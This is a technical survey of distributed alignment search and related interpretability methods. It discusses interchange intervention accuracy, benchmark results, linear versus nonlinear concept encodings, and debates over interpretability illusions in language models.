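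It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, and mixes base and source in that proportion. A coordinate with a weight of 0.3, for example, takes 30% of its value from the source. The weights depend on learned boundaries. Near the upper boundary b of a variable's block of coordinates, coordinate i gets the weight

σ((b − i)/β)

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and β controls how gradual the change is. A similar factor handles the lower boundary. Suppose b is 10. When β is 50, this factor is 0.52 for coordinate 5 and 0.48 for coordinate 15, so the loss changes smoothly as b moves. When β is 0.1, the values are practically 1 and 0. Training lowers β from 50 to 0.1, which turns the soft mixture into an ordinary swap of a definite number of coordinates.

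Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and told the model to answer yes only if the amount was within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They tested four algorithms:

| Variables in the algorithm | Best IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 |
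| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 |
| The range as a whole | 0.72 |

All four algorithms solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's answers alone could not distinguish them. The baselines were about 0.50 for the two algorithms that check limits and 0.60 for the other two. The evidence therefore favours the limit checks, each of which needed only 5% to 10% of the hidden state.

The alignments also worked under new conditions. One trained on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.95 on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. Either adding irrelevant sentences to the prompt or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No" lowered the score for the two-limit algorithm only from 0.86 to 0.83.

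Wu and colleagues ran the method on a model with the same architecture but random weights, which could not do the task. Some alignments still reached an IIA of 0.69, close to the 0.66 that always predicting the most common answer would give. The IIA of these alignments fell to 0 in every robustness check.

### How DAS compares with other methods

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares DAS with other ways of locating a variable on the same models and test pairs. In two of its tasks, the model answers multiple-choice questions. One task asks about the colour of an object named in the prompt, and the other asks about school science. The algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. Some pairs differ in both position and letter, so swapping the position should give a different answer from swapping the letter.

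Mueller and colleagues tested five methods:

- **Full vector** swaps the entire hidden state.
- **Neurons** learns which entries of the hidden state to swap.
- **PCA** does the same with principal components, the directions along which hidden states vary most.
- **SAE** does the same with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary.
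- **DAS** learns its own subspace.

The scores below are percentages for Llama 3.1 8B. Each is the average IIA over the layers, with the best layer in brackets. The random baseline comes from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026), which swapped random subspaces at the same places.

| Method | Colour: position | Colour: letter | Science: position | Science: letter | Addition: carry |
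|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 33 (33) | 16 (31) | 33 (33) | 17 (28) | 26 (26) |
| Full vector | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 47 (72) | 68 (100) | 35 (45) |
| Neurons | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 69 (82) | 85 (100) | 47 (58) |
| PCA | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 72 (83) | 84 (100) | 37 (56) |
| SAE | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 55 (67) | 74 (94) | 38 (55) |
| DAS | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 74 (84) | 88 (99) | 54 (65) |

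DAS has the highest average in every column. The best-layer scores for the answer letter are less informative, because even swapping the full vector scores 100. At some layer, the hidden state at the chosen token evidently contains little besides the letter that affects the answer. Position is a better test because the search has to separate position from the letter.

SAE features did worse than neurons in all five columns. A "neuron" here is one entry of the hidden state, and the method may select many at once, so the result doesn't imply that single entries represent the variables.

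DAS can also do worse than selecting neurons. In the smaller model Gemma 2 2B, DAS averaged 31 on the carry, while neuron selection averaged 33. At the best layer, DAS scored 35 and neuron selection scored 43. Any set of neurons spans a subspace, so a perfect search over subspaces of the same size would have scored at least as high. Either gradient descent missed a better rotation or DAS had too few dimensions.

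Later entries to the benchmark improved on DAS. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a nonlinear alignment map raised the average score for position in the colour questions from 77 to 81. However, such flexible maps may fit variables that the model doesn't contain.

### What an IIA below 100% means

A score can be imperfect for several reasons. The network may make mistakes at the task, as Alpaca did on 15% of its prompts, in which case an error-free algorithm can't fully match it. MIB reduces this problem by keeping only pairs on which the model answers correctly without intervention. The search may also have used the wrong layer, position or k, or stopped at a poor rotation.

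The hypothesis may also be right for some inputs and wrong for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find out which. They draw a graph in which each point is an input, and connect two inputs if swapping activations between them gives the output that the algorithm predicts in both directions. They then look for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of pairs are connected.

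In their simplest example, they trained a small GPT-2 model to compute (A and B) or C, where A, B and C are each true half the time. They used DAS to align the final answer with a place in layer 7 and got an IIA of about 78%. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "A and B" was true. Swaps worked well within each group but poorly between them.

This pattern makes sense if the subspace carries only C. If "A and B" is false for both inputs, the answer is just C, so swapping C has the same effect as swapping the answer. If "A and B" is true for both, the answer is true whatever C is. The swap can give the wrong answer only if the inputs differ on "A and B" and C is false in the source. Assuming that A, B and C are independent, the inputs differ on "A and B" with probability 2 × ¼ × ¾, or 37.5%, and C is false in half of those cases. The expected IIA is therefore 81%, close to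 the measured value. Li and colleagues used the buckets to add "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable, and recovered the whole formula by repeating the procedure.

They found a similar split in Gemma 2 2B. The model read ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. They hypothesized that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were interchangeable overall, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one.

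However, a high score within a bucket can be trivial. In a test on facts about cities, a subspace for a city's language had an IIA of 14.3% overall, but about 98% within buckets of mostly English-speaking or mostly Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the output, so the 98% mainly shows that the swap leaves the output intact.

Several mechanisms may also compete on the same input. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi et al., 2026) examines how models choose pronouns. For example, a text might call a technician "they" and then a customer "she" before the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. The model could retrieve the technician's pronoun, repeat the most recent pronoun, or follow a stereotype about the job. Boundless DAS found a subspace for each mechanism, with IIAs that varied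 widely between models and datasets. No single mechanism explained the models' choices, but a weighted combination of the three predicted 91% to 99.5% of them. A researcher who tested only one of these hypotheses might have rejected it because of a middling score.

Low scores are weaker evidence than high ones. Wu and colleagues note that failing to find an alignment doesn't prove none exists, since the network may represent the variable nonlinearly, or the researcher may not have thought of the right algorithm. An IIA of 100% does establish a correct causal description, though others may be equally correct.

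### The cost of adding concepts

For BERT, Geiger and colleagues estimated that trying every set of 32 neurons out of 768 would take about 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds, while DAS took 1,105 seconds. But each DAS run covers only one place in the network, so the number of runs grows as researchers add concepts, layers and positions.

According to Wu and colleagues, the number of searches DAS needs grows as O(n × m), where n is the number of dimensions in the hidden state and m is the number of variables. The factor n comes from trying every k. Boundless DAS learns k, which reduces the number of searches to O(m). Each search still takes more computation in larger models. For example, the rotation matrix for Alpaca's 4,096 dimensions has 16.8 million entries.

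Searching for ten concepts at four token positions in every layer of a 32-layer model takes 32 × 4 × 10 = 1,280 trained alignments, even with Boundless DAS. Each alignment in the Alpaca study took about 1.5 hours on one A100 GPU, so the full search would need about 1,920 GPU-hours, or 80 days on a single GPU. Wu and colleagues trained each alignment with three passes over 20,000 pairs, so the search would involve about 77 million activation interventions. Trying every k with ordinary DAS would increase the number of alignments to about 5.2 million.

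The number of alignments grows in proportion to the number of concepts, so a hundred concepts would need 12,800. The number of tests needed to check that intervening on one concept's subspace doesn't affect the other concepts grows faster, from 90 at each place in the network for ten concepts to 9,900 for a hundred. These tests need no further training.

Researchers can reduce the sweep in several ways:

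- **Test fewer layers.** Wu and colleagues used seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, and Trinley and colleagues used every second layer. Seven layers would bring the example down to 280 alignments.
- **Learn the position.** HyperDAS, a 2025 method that Muratore and Mathis describe briefly, uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, to search over token positions. If this replaced the four separate searches at each layer, 320 runs would remain, though each would also have to train the hypernetwork.
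- **Screen with gradients.** Mueller and colleagues describe attribution patching, which extends the gradient estimates used for neurons to other components. If a researcher used it to choose the eight most promising of the 128 combinations of layer and position, ten concepts would need 80 alignments. The estimates apply only to existing components, though, not to directions that DAS has yet to learn.
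- **Screen with full swaps.** Trinley and colleagues considered a full DAS search infeasible for models with 32 to 72 billion parameters. They swapped entire hidden states on 200 examples instead and used the results to choose a layer.

Published studies differ greatly in how much data they use:

| Study | Task | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues | Equality of pairs | 640,000 | 19,200 |
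| Geiger and colleagues | Entailment | 10,000–24,000 | 1,000–1,920 |
| Wu and colleagues | Price ranges | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| MIB | Addition | 34,400 | 2,000 |
| MIB | Colour questions | 110 | 100 |
| Boguraev and colleagues | Subject number and other grammar | up to 400 | 100 |

The figure for Boguraev and colleagues is an upper limit, based on 100 training steps with four pairs each. They fitted a single direction, which has far fewer adjustable numbers than a subspace with hundreds of dimensions. All of these figures show how many pairs were enough to get a good score on a particular task, and none is a proven minimum. The researchers could usually generate more pairs easily from templates.

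### Doing without a full algorithm

DAS requires the researcher to write an algorithm for the task. This is easy for addition but hard for, say, school science questions, where no short program finds the right answer. Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA uses only the algorithm's output. In their method, Programmable Semantic Interventions, the researcher specifies that output directly.

The researcher provides a list of the answers that correspond to the variable's possible values, and a rule for how a swap should change the answer. Suppose the variable is the position of the correct option, and the base question asks for the colour of coconuts, with four options labelled X, C, P and A. The list is those four labels in order. The rule is that after a swap, the model should favour the position it favoured for the source.

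The method gets the rest from the frozen model's probabilities for the answer labels. If the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the other labels 0.05, the method divides by the total, 0.85, to get (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06). It does the same calculation for the source question, whose labels may be K, B, Q and D. If the model strongly prefers D, the fourth option, swapping in the source's position should make it answer A, the fourth option in the question about coconuts. Training adjusts a subspace until the model's probabilities after the swap match the source's as closely as possible. The researcher can pair questions at random and doesn't need to know the correct answers.

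On MIB, the method scored about as well as DAS. For Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 80 to DAS's 74 on position in the science questions, and 52 to DAS's 54 on the carry. It did worse than DAS on the facts about cities. Some of its gains came from more data and longer training, and the two methods were about equal when Muratore and Mathis trained them on the same amount of data for the same length of time.

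The method's clearest advantage is on questions that the model gets wrong. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on 2,241 science questions, of which Gemma 2 2B answered 79.7% correctly. They then tested 111 pairs in which the model had answered the source question wrongly. With their method, the model gave the source's wrong answer 85.9% of the time after the swap, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. Correct answers describe the task and can differ from what the model computed, which is what an interchange intervention is supposed to transfer.

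The researcher still has to know which answers the variable affects, and how. For the carry, the list contains the sum with the carry and the sum without it, so the researcher has to do the addition to write the list. For subject number, the list could be just "is" and "are", but a subspace that encodes the upcoming verb form would fit that list equally well.

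## The assumption that concepts are encoded linearly

DAS can only rotate a hidden state, so it finds a concept only if some direction or subspace encodes it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) compares this assumption with a stricter one and a looser one. Each assumption permits a different alignment map φ, the invertible function that re-expresses the hidden state before a swap. After the swap, φ⁻¹ turns the coordinates back into ordinary activations.

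| Hypothesis | Where the network encodes a concept | Alignment map |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged basis | In separate neurons | Identity, φ(h) = h |
| Linear representation | In linear subspaces | Orthogonal matrix, φ(h) = Rh |
| Nonlinear representation | In any form | Any invertible function |

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, a for the grammatical number of the subject and b for that of the object, with 1 for plural and −1 for singular. The concept "subject and object have the same number" is true at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and false at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and no straight line separates the two pairs. The nonlinear map φ(a, b) = (ab, b), an example of the third kind of map, puts the concept in its first coordinate. It maps the state (1, −1) to (−1, −1). Changing the first coordinate to 1 and inverting the map gives a = −1 and b = −1, so the subject now agrees with the object, and the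 object is unchanged.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which networks represent all features as linear directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some features that way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) considers the strong form almost certainly false for transformers, but finds plenty of evidence that directions approximate some concepts well. A researcher therefore needs to know whether the assumption holds for the concept they want to locate.

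### Three claims about linearity

Discussions of linearity often conflate three claims: a linear probe can read out a concept, adding a fixed vector changes the concept's value, and the concept's values lie along one line. Days of the week are a better test case for distinguishing these claims than subject number, because subject number has only two values and any two points lie on a line.

Suppose a network places the seven days evenly around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). A straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so seven linear probes can read out the day. But no single vector moves every day to the next. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.21), which is still closer to Thursday than to any other day.

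The circle still lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. Swapping both coordinates can turn Thursday into any other day, so DAS could find this concept with k = 2 but not with k = 1.

Linear encoding doesn't guarantee linear readout. In superposition, concept directions aren't exactly perpendicular, so a linear probe for one concept picks up some of the others. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates the two properties and proves a gap between what linear and nonlinear decoding can achieve. Even when linear probes must be able to read every feature, the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons.

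### Why next-token prediction might produce linear encodings

The last step of a language model is already linear. The model multiplies the final hidden state f(x) for a context x by a vector g(y) for each possible next token y, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. For two tokens, this means that

log [p(are | x) / p(is | x)] = f(x) · (g(are) − g(is))

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, extend this from tokens to concepts. They assume that a set of discrete concepts c generates the text, that the context is related to the next token only through those concepts, and that the model has learned the true probabilities. The argument then runs as follows:

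1. By Bayes' rule, log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y). Averaging over c with weights p(c | y) gives a weighted sum of the values log p(c | x), plus a term that depends only on y, minus a remainder.
2. Subtracting the same equation for a reference token y₀ leaves f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) on the left.
3. Doing this for as many tokens as the hidden state has dimensions gives a system of linear equations, which can be solved for f(x).

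If the remainder is negligible, the solution is

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

The bracket is a list with one entry for each combination of concept values. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for every context. The approximation needs four conditions:

- **Diversity.** For a hidden state with m dimensions, there are m + 1 tokens whose vectors g differ in m independent directions.
- **Approximate invertibility.** The context and next token together almost determine the concepts. The probability ε that the most likely combination is wrong must approach zero.
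- **Similar tokens.** The distributions p(c | y) for the chosen tokens differ very little. The total variation distance between them, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, must shrink faster than 1/|log ε|.
- **Coverage.** Exchanging one chosen token for another changes log p(c | x, y) by at most a small amount δ, which also approaches zero.

The first condition is mild, because randomly initialised vectors almost always satisfy it. The third is harder to accept. Words such as "is" and "are" are strong evidence about grammatical number, so their distributions over concepts differ greatly. The entries of A also come from the differences between the chosen tokens' distributions, which the condition requires to be small.

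Where the formula holds, it explains why concepts might have directions. If two contexts differ only in subject number, the difference between their hidden states depends only on how the log-probabilities of singular and plural change. For a two-valued concept, this difference lies along a single direction, and adding that direction to a hidden state shifts the probabilities of the two values. The day of the week has seven values, each with its own log-probability and column in A, so the theorem predicts a linear subspace of more than one dimension.

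A later paper by an overlapping group, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, replaces the combinations with individual concepts:

f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁ | x); …; log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b

For ten two-valued concepts, this shortens the list from 1,024 entries to 20. It requires that the context alone almost determine every concept and that versions of the diversity and similarity conditions hold. The formula alone isn't enough to recover the concepts, because many different mixtures produce the same hidden states. The proposed method therefore also assumes that only a few concepts are active in any one context.

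To test the 2025 theorem on real models, Liu, Gong and colleagues used word pairs for 27 two-valued concepts. For each concept, they computed the differences between the paired words' hidden states and trained a linear classifier to tell the concept's two values apart. In Llama 2 and Pythia models, the differences aligned with the classifiers for the same concept and much less with classifiers for other concepts, as the theorem predicts. The agreement within a concept is weak evidence, because the classifiers were trained on the same pairs. The test also involved no interventions.

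Both theorems concern the final hidden state, just before the model scores the next token. Most of the searches described so far take place in middle layers, where the argument from the output step doesn't apply directly. There are more general reasons to expect linearity in those layers. Networks consist largely of linear operations, which can easily read and change information stored along directions. Interventions along single directions have also changed sentiment and refusal as expected.

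### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that need more than one dimension. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can divide it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A feature for the location of a place could divide into latitude and longitude, and a feature for dog breeds could divide into a separate direction for each breed. A feature whose values form a circle is irreducible because it can't be divided in either way.

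"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" groups similar features from sparse autoencoders and finds that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months as circles, in calendar order. It then tests whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143.

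Engels and colleagues intervened on the hidden state at the token for the starting day or month. They fitted a linear map from the top five principal components of the hidden state to a circle. They then replaced the point for the actual day with the point for another day, and set the rest of the hidden state to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the models' answers almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state. A two-dimensional linear subspace was therefore enough to encode the day in these prompts.

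When Engels and colleagues moved the point representing a day of the week to positions that no day occupies, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. This is evidence against a one-dimensional encoding, but not against encoding in a linear subspace. They agree that their features are linear in the sense that the features lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

They also found that "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday on the circle than "very late on Monday" does, which suggests that the circle represents continuous time. But the surrounding words might instead shift the whole pattern. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) distinguishes these possibilities by putting all seven days into the same natural contexts and comparing the hidden states.

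### Llama adds numbers instead of moving round the circle

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converting 14 into February. A model that represents the months as a circle could instead move halfway round it.

They used DAS to find where the model combines its inputs. At the last token of the prompt, just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the subspace for the starting month or day changed the answer as predicted in over 95% of cases. Immediately after that MLP, the success rate for months dropped by about 80 percentage points. Meanwhile, swapping the subspace for the answer began to work, and it succeeded in 100% of cases after the layer. Yet probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer at this position until layers 22 to 25.

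To identify what the model had computed in the meantime, Feucht and colleagues swapped activations between tasks. Copying the answer subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying it from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Swaps in this direction gave the predicted sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never produced a month.

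After the swaps, the model also output different numbers for sums that correspond to the same month, such as three and fifteen, which both correspond to March. When the model answered a month question incorrectly, such as which month is twenty months after October, the swap still recovered the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

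The sums also have a circular structure, but with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 instead of 12 or 7. The number 14 has the same angle as 4 on the circle with period 10, and as all other even numbers on the circle with period 2. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes for these angles on addition problems, then used them to change the answers to questions about months, days and hours. They had to multiply the size of the circles by ten, so these features alone may not determine the answer.

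About 0.2% of the MLP neurons in layer 18 (28 neurons) perform most of the addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, whereas setting all the others in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%.

This is consistent with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which changed the starting day and thereby changed the answer. The answer would change whether the model moved round the circle or turned the day into a number. In both studies, a linear subspace contains the concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best subspaces had 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours, usually the largest size tested. A search limited to one direction or one plane might therefore have missed much of what the model uses.

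### Recurrent networks that encode position by magnitude

The clearest counterexample to encoding in separate subspaces comes from gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single hidden state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 possible symbols, and then repeat them. Each position in the sequence is a concept, and its value is the token at that position.

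Csordás and colleagues first used a version of DAS to look for a separate linear subspace for each position. They then looked for subspaces that held pairs of neighbouring tokens. Both searches failed in the smallest networks, even though those networks repeated at least 95% of the sequences correctly.

| Accuracy of the intervention, by size of hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
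| One subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per neighbouring pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Magnitude | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The small networks store a given token along the same direction wherever it occurs in the sequence, and encode its position by the size of the vector. The number 3.52 similarly stores the digits 3, 5 and 2 at different scales. The network outputs the token with the largest vector, receives that token as its next input, removes it from the hidden state, then reads the next largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

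To change the token at position j, they learned a vector E for each token and a scale s_j for each position:

h′ = h + s_j (E[new] − E[old])

In the digit example, adding (7 − 5) × 0.1 changes the 5 to a 7 and gives 3.72. This intervention only adds a vector, but a linear or nonlinear probe reading all the positions at once could not decode the sequence. Adding a vector can therefore change a concept even when a linear probe can't read it out.

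All the positions share the same directions, so no linear subspace contains one position without the others. The whole hidden state contains them all, so swapping it would replace the entire sequence. A larger k wouldn't help here, though it would with a circle.

DAS worked on small control networks that did not receive their own outputs as inputs, so size alone doesn't explain why it failed on the small networks that did. The magnitude intervention also works in the largest networks, but these have a linear subspace for each position, so its success doesn't show that they rely on magnitude.

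Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn similar codes, but did not test this. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no pretrained large language model was then known to encode a causal variable nonlinearly. This is weaker evidence for linearity than it sounds, because most intervention methods search only for linear encodings.

### With unrestricted maps, any network matches any algorithm

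The obvious remedy is to replace the rotation in DAS with a more flexible function. Sutter and colleagues prove that removing every restriction makes the search uninformative. For any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, there is an alignment map that gives perfect agreement on interchange interventions, provided that the following conditions hold:

- **Countable inputs.** The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite strings of text can.
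- **Injectivity.** Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost surely true of transformers with random weights if the numbers have unlimited precision.
- **Strict surjectivity.** From every layer, each possible output can be reached: some hidden state makes the network give it a higher score than any other output.
- **Enough room.** The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable in the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one to spare in each layer.

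The proof constructs φ so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. This is possible because there are uncountably many real numbers with which to label only countably many hidden states. Any variable in any algorithm can then be computed from any coordinate.

Suppose there are only two inputs, "the key" and "the keys", and φ gives their hidden states the coordinates (1, 1) and (2, 2). The researcher claims that the first coordinate is subject number. Swapping it from "the keys" into "the key" gives (2, 1), which belongs to neither input, so φ⁻¹ can still map this point to any unused hidden state. The algorithm predicts "are", so the construction maps (2, 1) to an unused state that makes the network output "are". Surjectivity guarantees that such a state exists. The construction likewise maps (1, 2) to a state that makes the network output "is".

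Every swap now gives the predicted answer, but only because the answers are built into the map. The construction doesn't depend on how the network represents number, so it would work just as well for an algorithm that used a different variable. The full proof repeats this procedure layer by layer. A rotation can't store arbitrary answers this way, because its values at a few points determine its values at all their linear combinations.

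### Perfect scores in networks with random weights

To test whether the maps that exist in theory can be learned, Sutter and colleagues used reversible residual networks, which are neural networks designed to be easy to invert, as alignment maps. They first returned to the task of judging whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS study. With the nonlinear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights.

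However, an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed at about 50% even with the nonlinear map. Further tests suggested that the hidden states contained the object's identity but that the map was too small to use it. A perfect alignment may therefore exist even when a given map can't learn it.

The second task was indirect object identification. The model reads a text that introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then describes one giving something to the other. If the text ends with "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's only variable records whether the names appear in the same order both times or in reverse order the second time. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, intervening at the middle layer.

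With the nonlinear map, IIA was 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. These models had learned nothing about language, so they couldn't identify an indirect object. The trained 31-million and 70-million-parameter models couldn't do the task either. The algorithm still aligned with them, though less accurately than with their untrained versions. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

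The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA throughout training, even before the first step. One-layer and two-layer maps reached perfect IIA only later in training. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and was close to perfect only at the end.

### The dilemma and possible replies

Researchers may miss concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly if they allow only linear maps, but they can find concepts that aren't there if they allow any map. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. It also applies to improvements over DAS. When a nonlinear map beat DAS on the MIB benchmark, for example, the gain might have come from a nonlinear part of the model's encoding or from the map itself.

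One reply is to limit the complexity of the map. Researchers who faced the same problem with probes proposed plotting accuracy against complexity, or measuring how much information it takes to describe the probe, in addition to the control with random labels. The equivalent here would be to report IIA for increasingly complex maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, this would show that simple maps work only after training, which a single score from the eight-layer map would not show. But there is no agreed way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map, and the debate about probes never settled this either.

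A useful check is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. In the Pythia experiment, the eight-layer map fails this check because it scores as well on the untrained model as on the trained one. The linear map does much better on the check, but its IIA is sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that linear maps can also learn part of the task.

Another reply is to require that the map generalise to new kinds of input. The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, since it needs complete information about the network and every swap. The maps learned in practice did work on unseen test examples, scoring 100% on them even in random networks. But when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA on the test set was low. An ordinary held-out test set is therefore not enough, and the test inputs should differ from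 the training inputs in ways that the algorithm ignores, such as the names. The theorem does not rule out a spurious map passing such a test, and a genuine map could fail it if trained on too little data.

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think that the network encodes the concept linearly. They lean towards thinking it does for indirect object identification, because the linear results track what the model can do, but say they can't formally justify the inference. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into one that imitates the variable the researcher is looking for.

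## High scores from directions the model does not use

Linear maps can still produce false findings, even though they can't store arbitrary answers the way unrestricted maps can. Swapping activations along a direction means measuring how the source and base differ along it, then adding that difference to the base along the same direction. One part of the direction can pick up the difference while an unrelated part affects the output. The swap then changes the output as predicted, even if the model never connects the two parts in normal operation.

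### A direction made from two unrelated parts

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) use a network small enough to check by hand to demonstrate the problem. The network takes a number x, computes the values of three neurons, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x.

- **h₁ is causally disconnected.** It copies the input, but nothing later in the network reads it.
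- **h₂ is dormant.** It is 0 for every input, although changing it would change the output.
- **h₃ carries the number** from the input to the output.

Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. We can also swap along v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which lies halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two hidden states differ by 2.83 along v, so the swap adds 2.83v, or (2, 2, 0), to the base. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

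The direction v gets a perfect score without including the neuron that carries the number. Neither h₁ nor h₂ would work alone, because the output does not depend on h₁ and swapping h₂ only replaces 0 with 0. Makelov and colleagues call this result an interpretability illusion.

They expect it to be common in the MLPs of transformers. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix turns their activations into 768 numbers for the residual stream. The matrix therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, where changes to the activations have no effect on the output. If two parts of a model pass information about a concept through the residual stream, an MLP between them will probably have a null-space direction that correlates with the concept. It will also have directions that can change the residual stream in the right way. DAS can combine the two even if the MLP plays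 no part in the task.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification. In this task, a text names two people and then repeats one name as the giver of something, and the model must supply the other name. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this information to predict the other name. The layer 8 MLP had appeared to contribute little.

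They used DAS to learn one direction for name position in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average, which is the aim of the swap.

| What the swap changes | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
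| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the main name-choosing heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its null-space part, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual direction passed both checks. The test sentences used different names, objects and templates from the training sentences, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP had learned.

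They recommend searching the residual stream because everything that earlier layers add at a token position passes through it. This prevents earlier components from sending the same information around the swap, which happens when a search is limited to an MLP.

The illusion also helps explain why ROME, a model-editing method that changes a fact by slightly adjusting one MLP's weights, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. For layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found interventions along a single direction that closely matched ROME's edits. These interventions had almost no effect without their null-space parts. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores a fact.

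### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They point out that a network's inputs make its activations vary in certain directions, and that there is no reason for those directions to be orthogonal to the null space of the next matrix. A direction that tracks a real variable will usually have a null-space component, so such a component isn't a sign that the direction is unfaithful.

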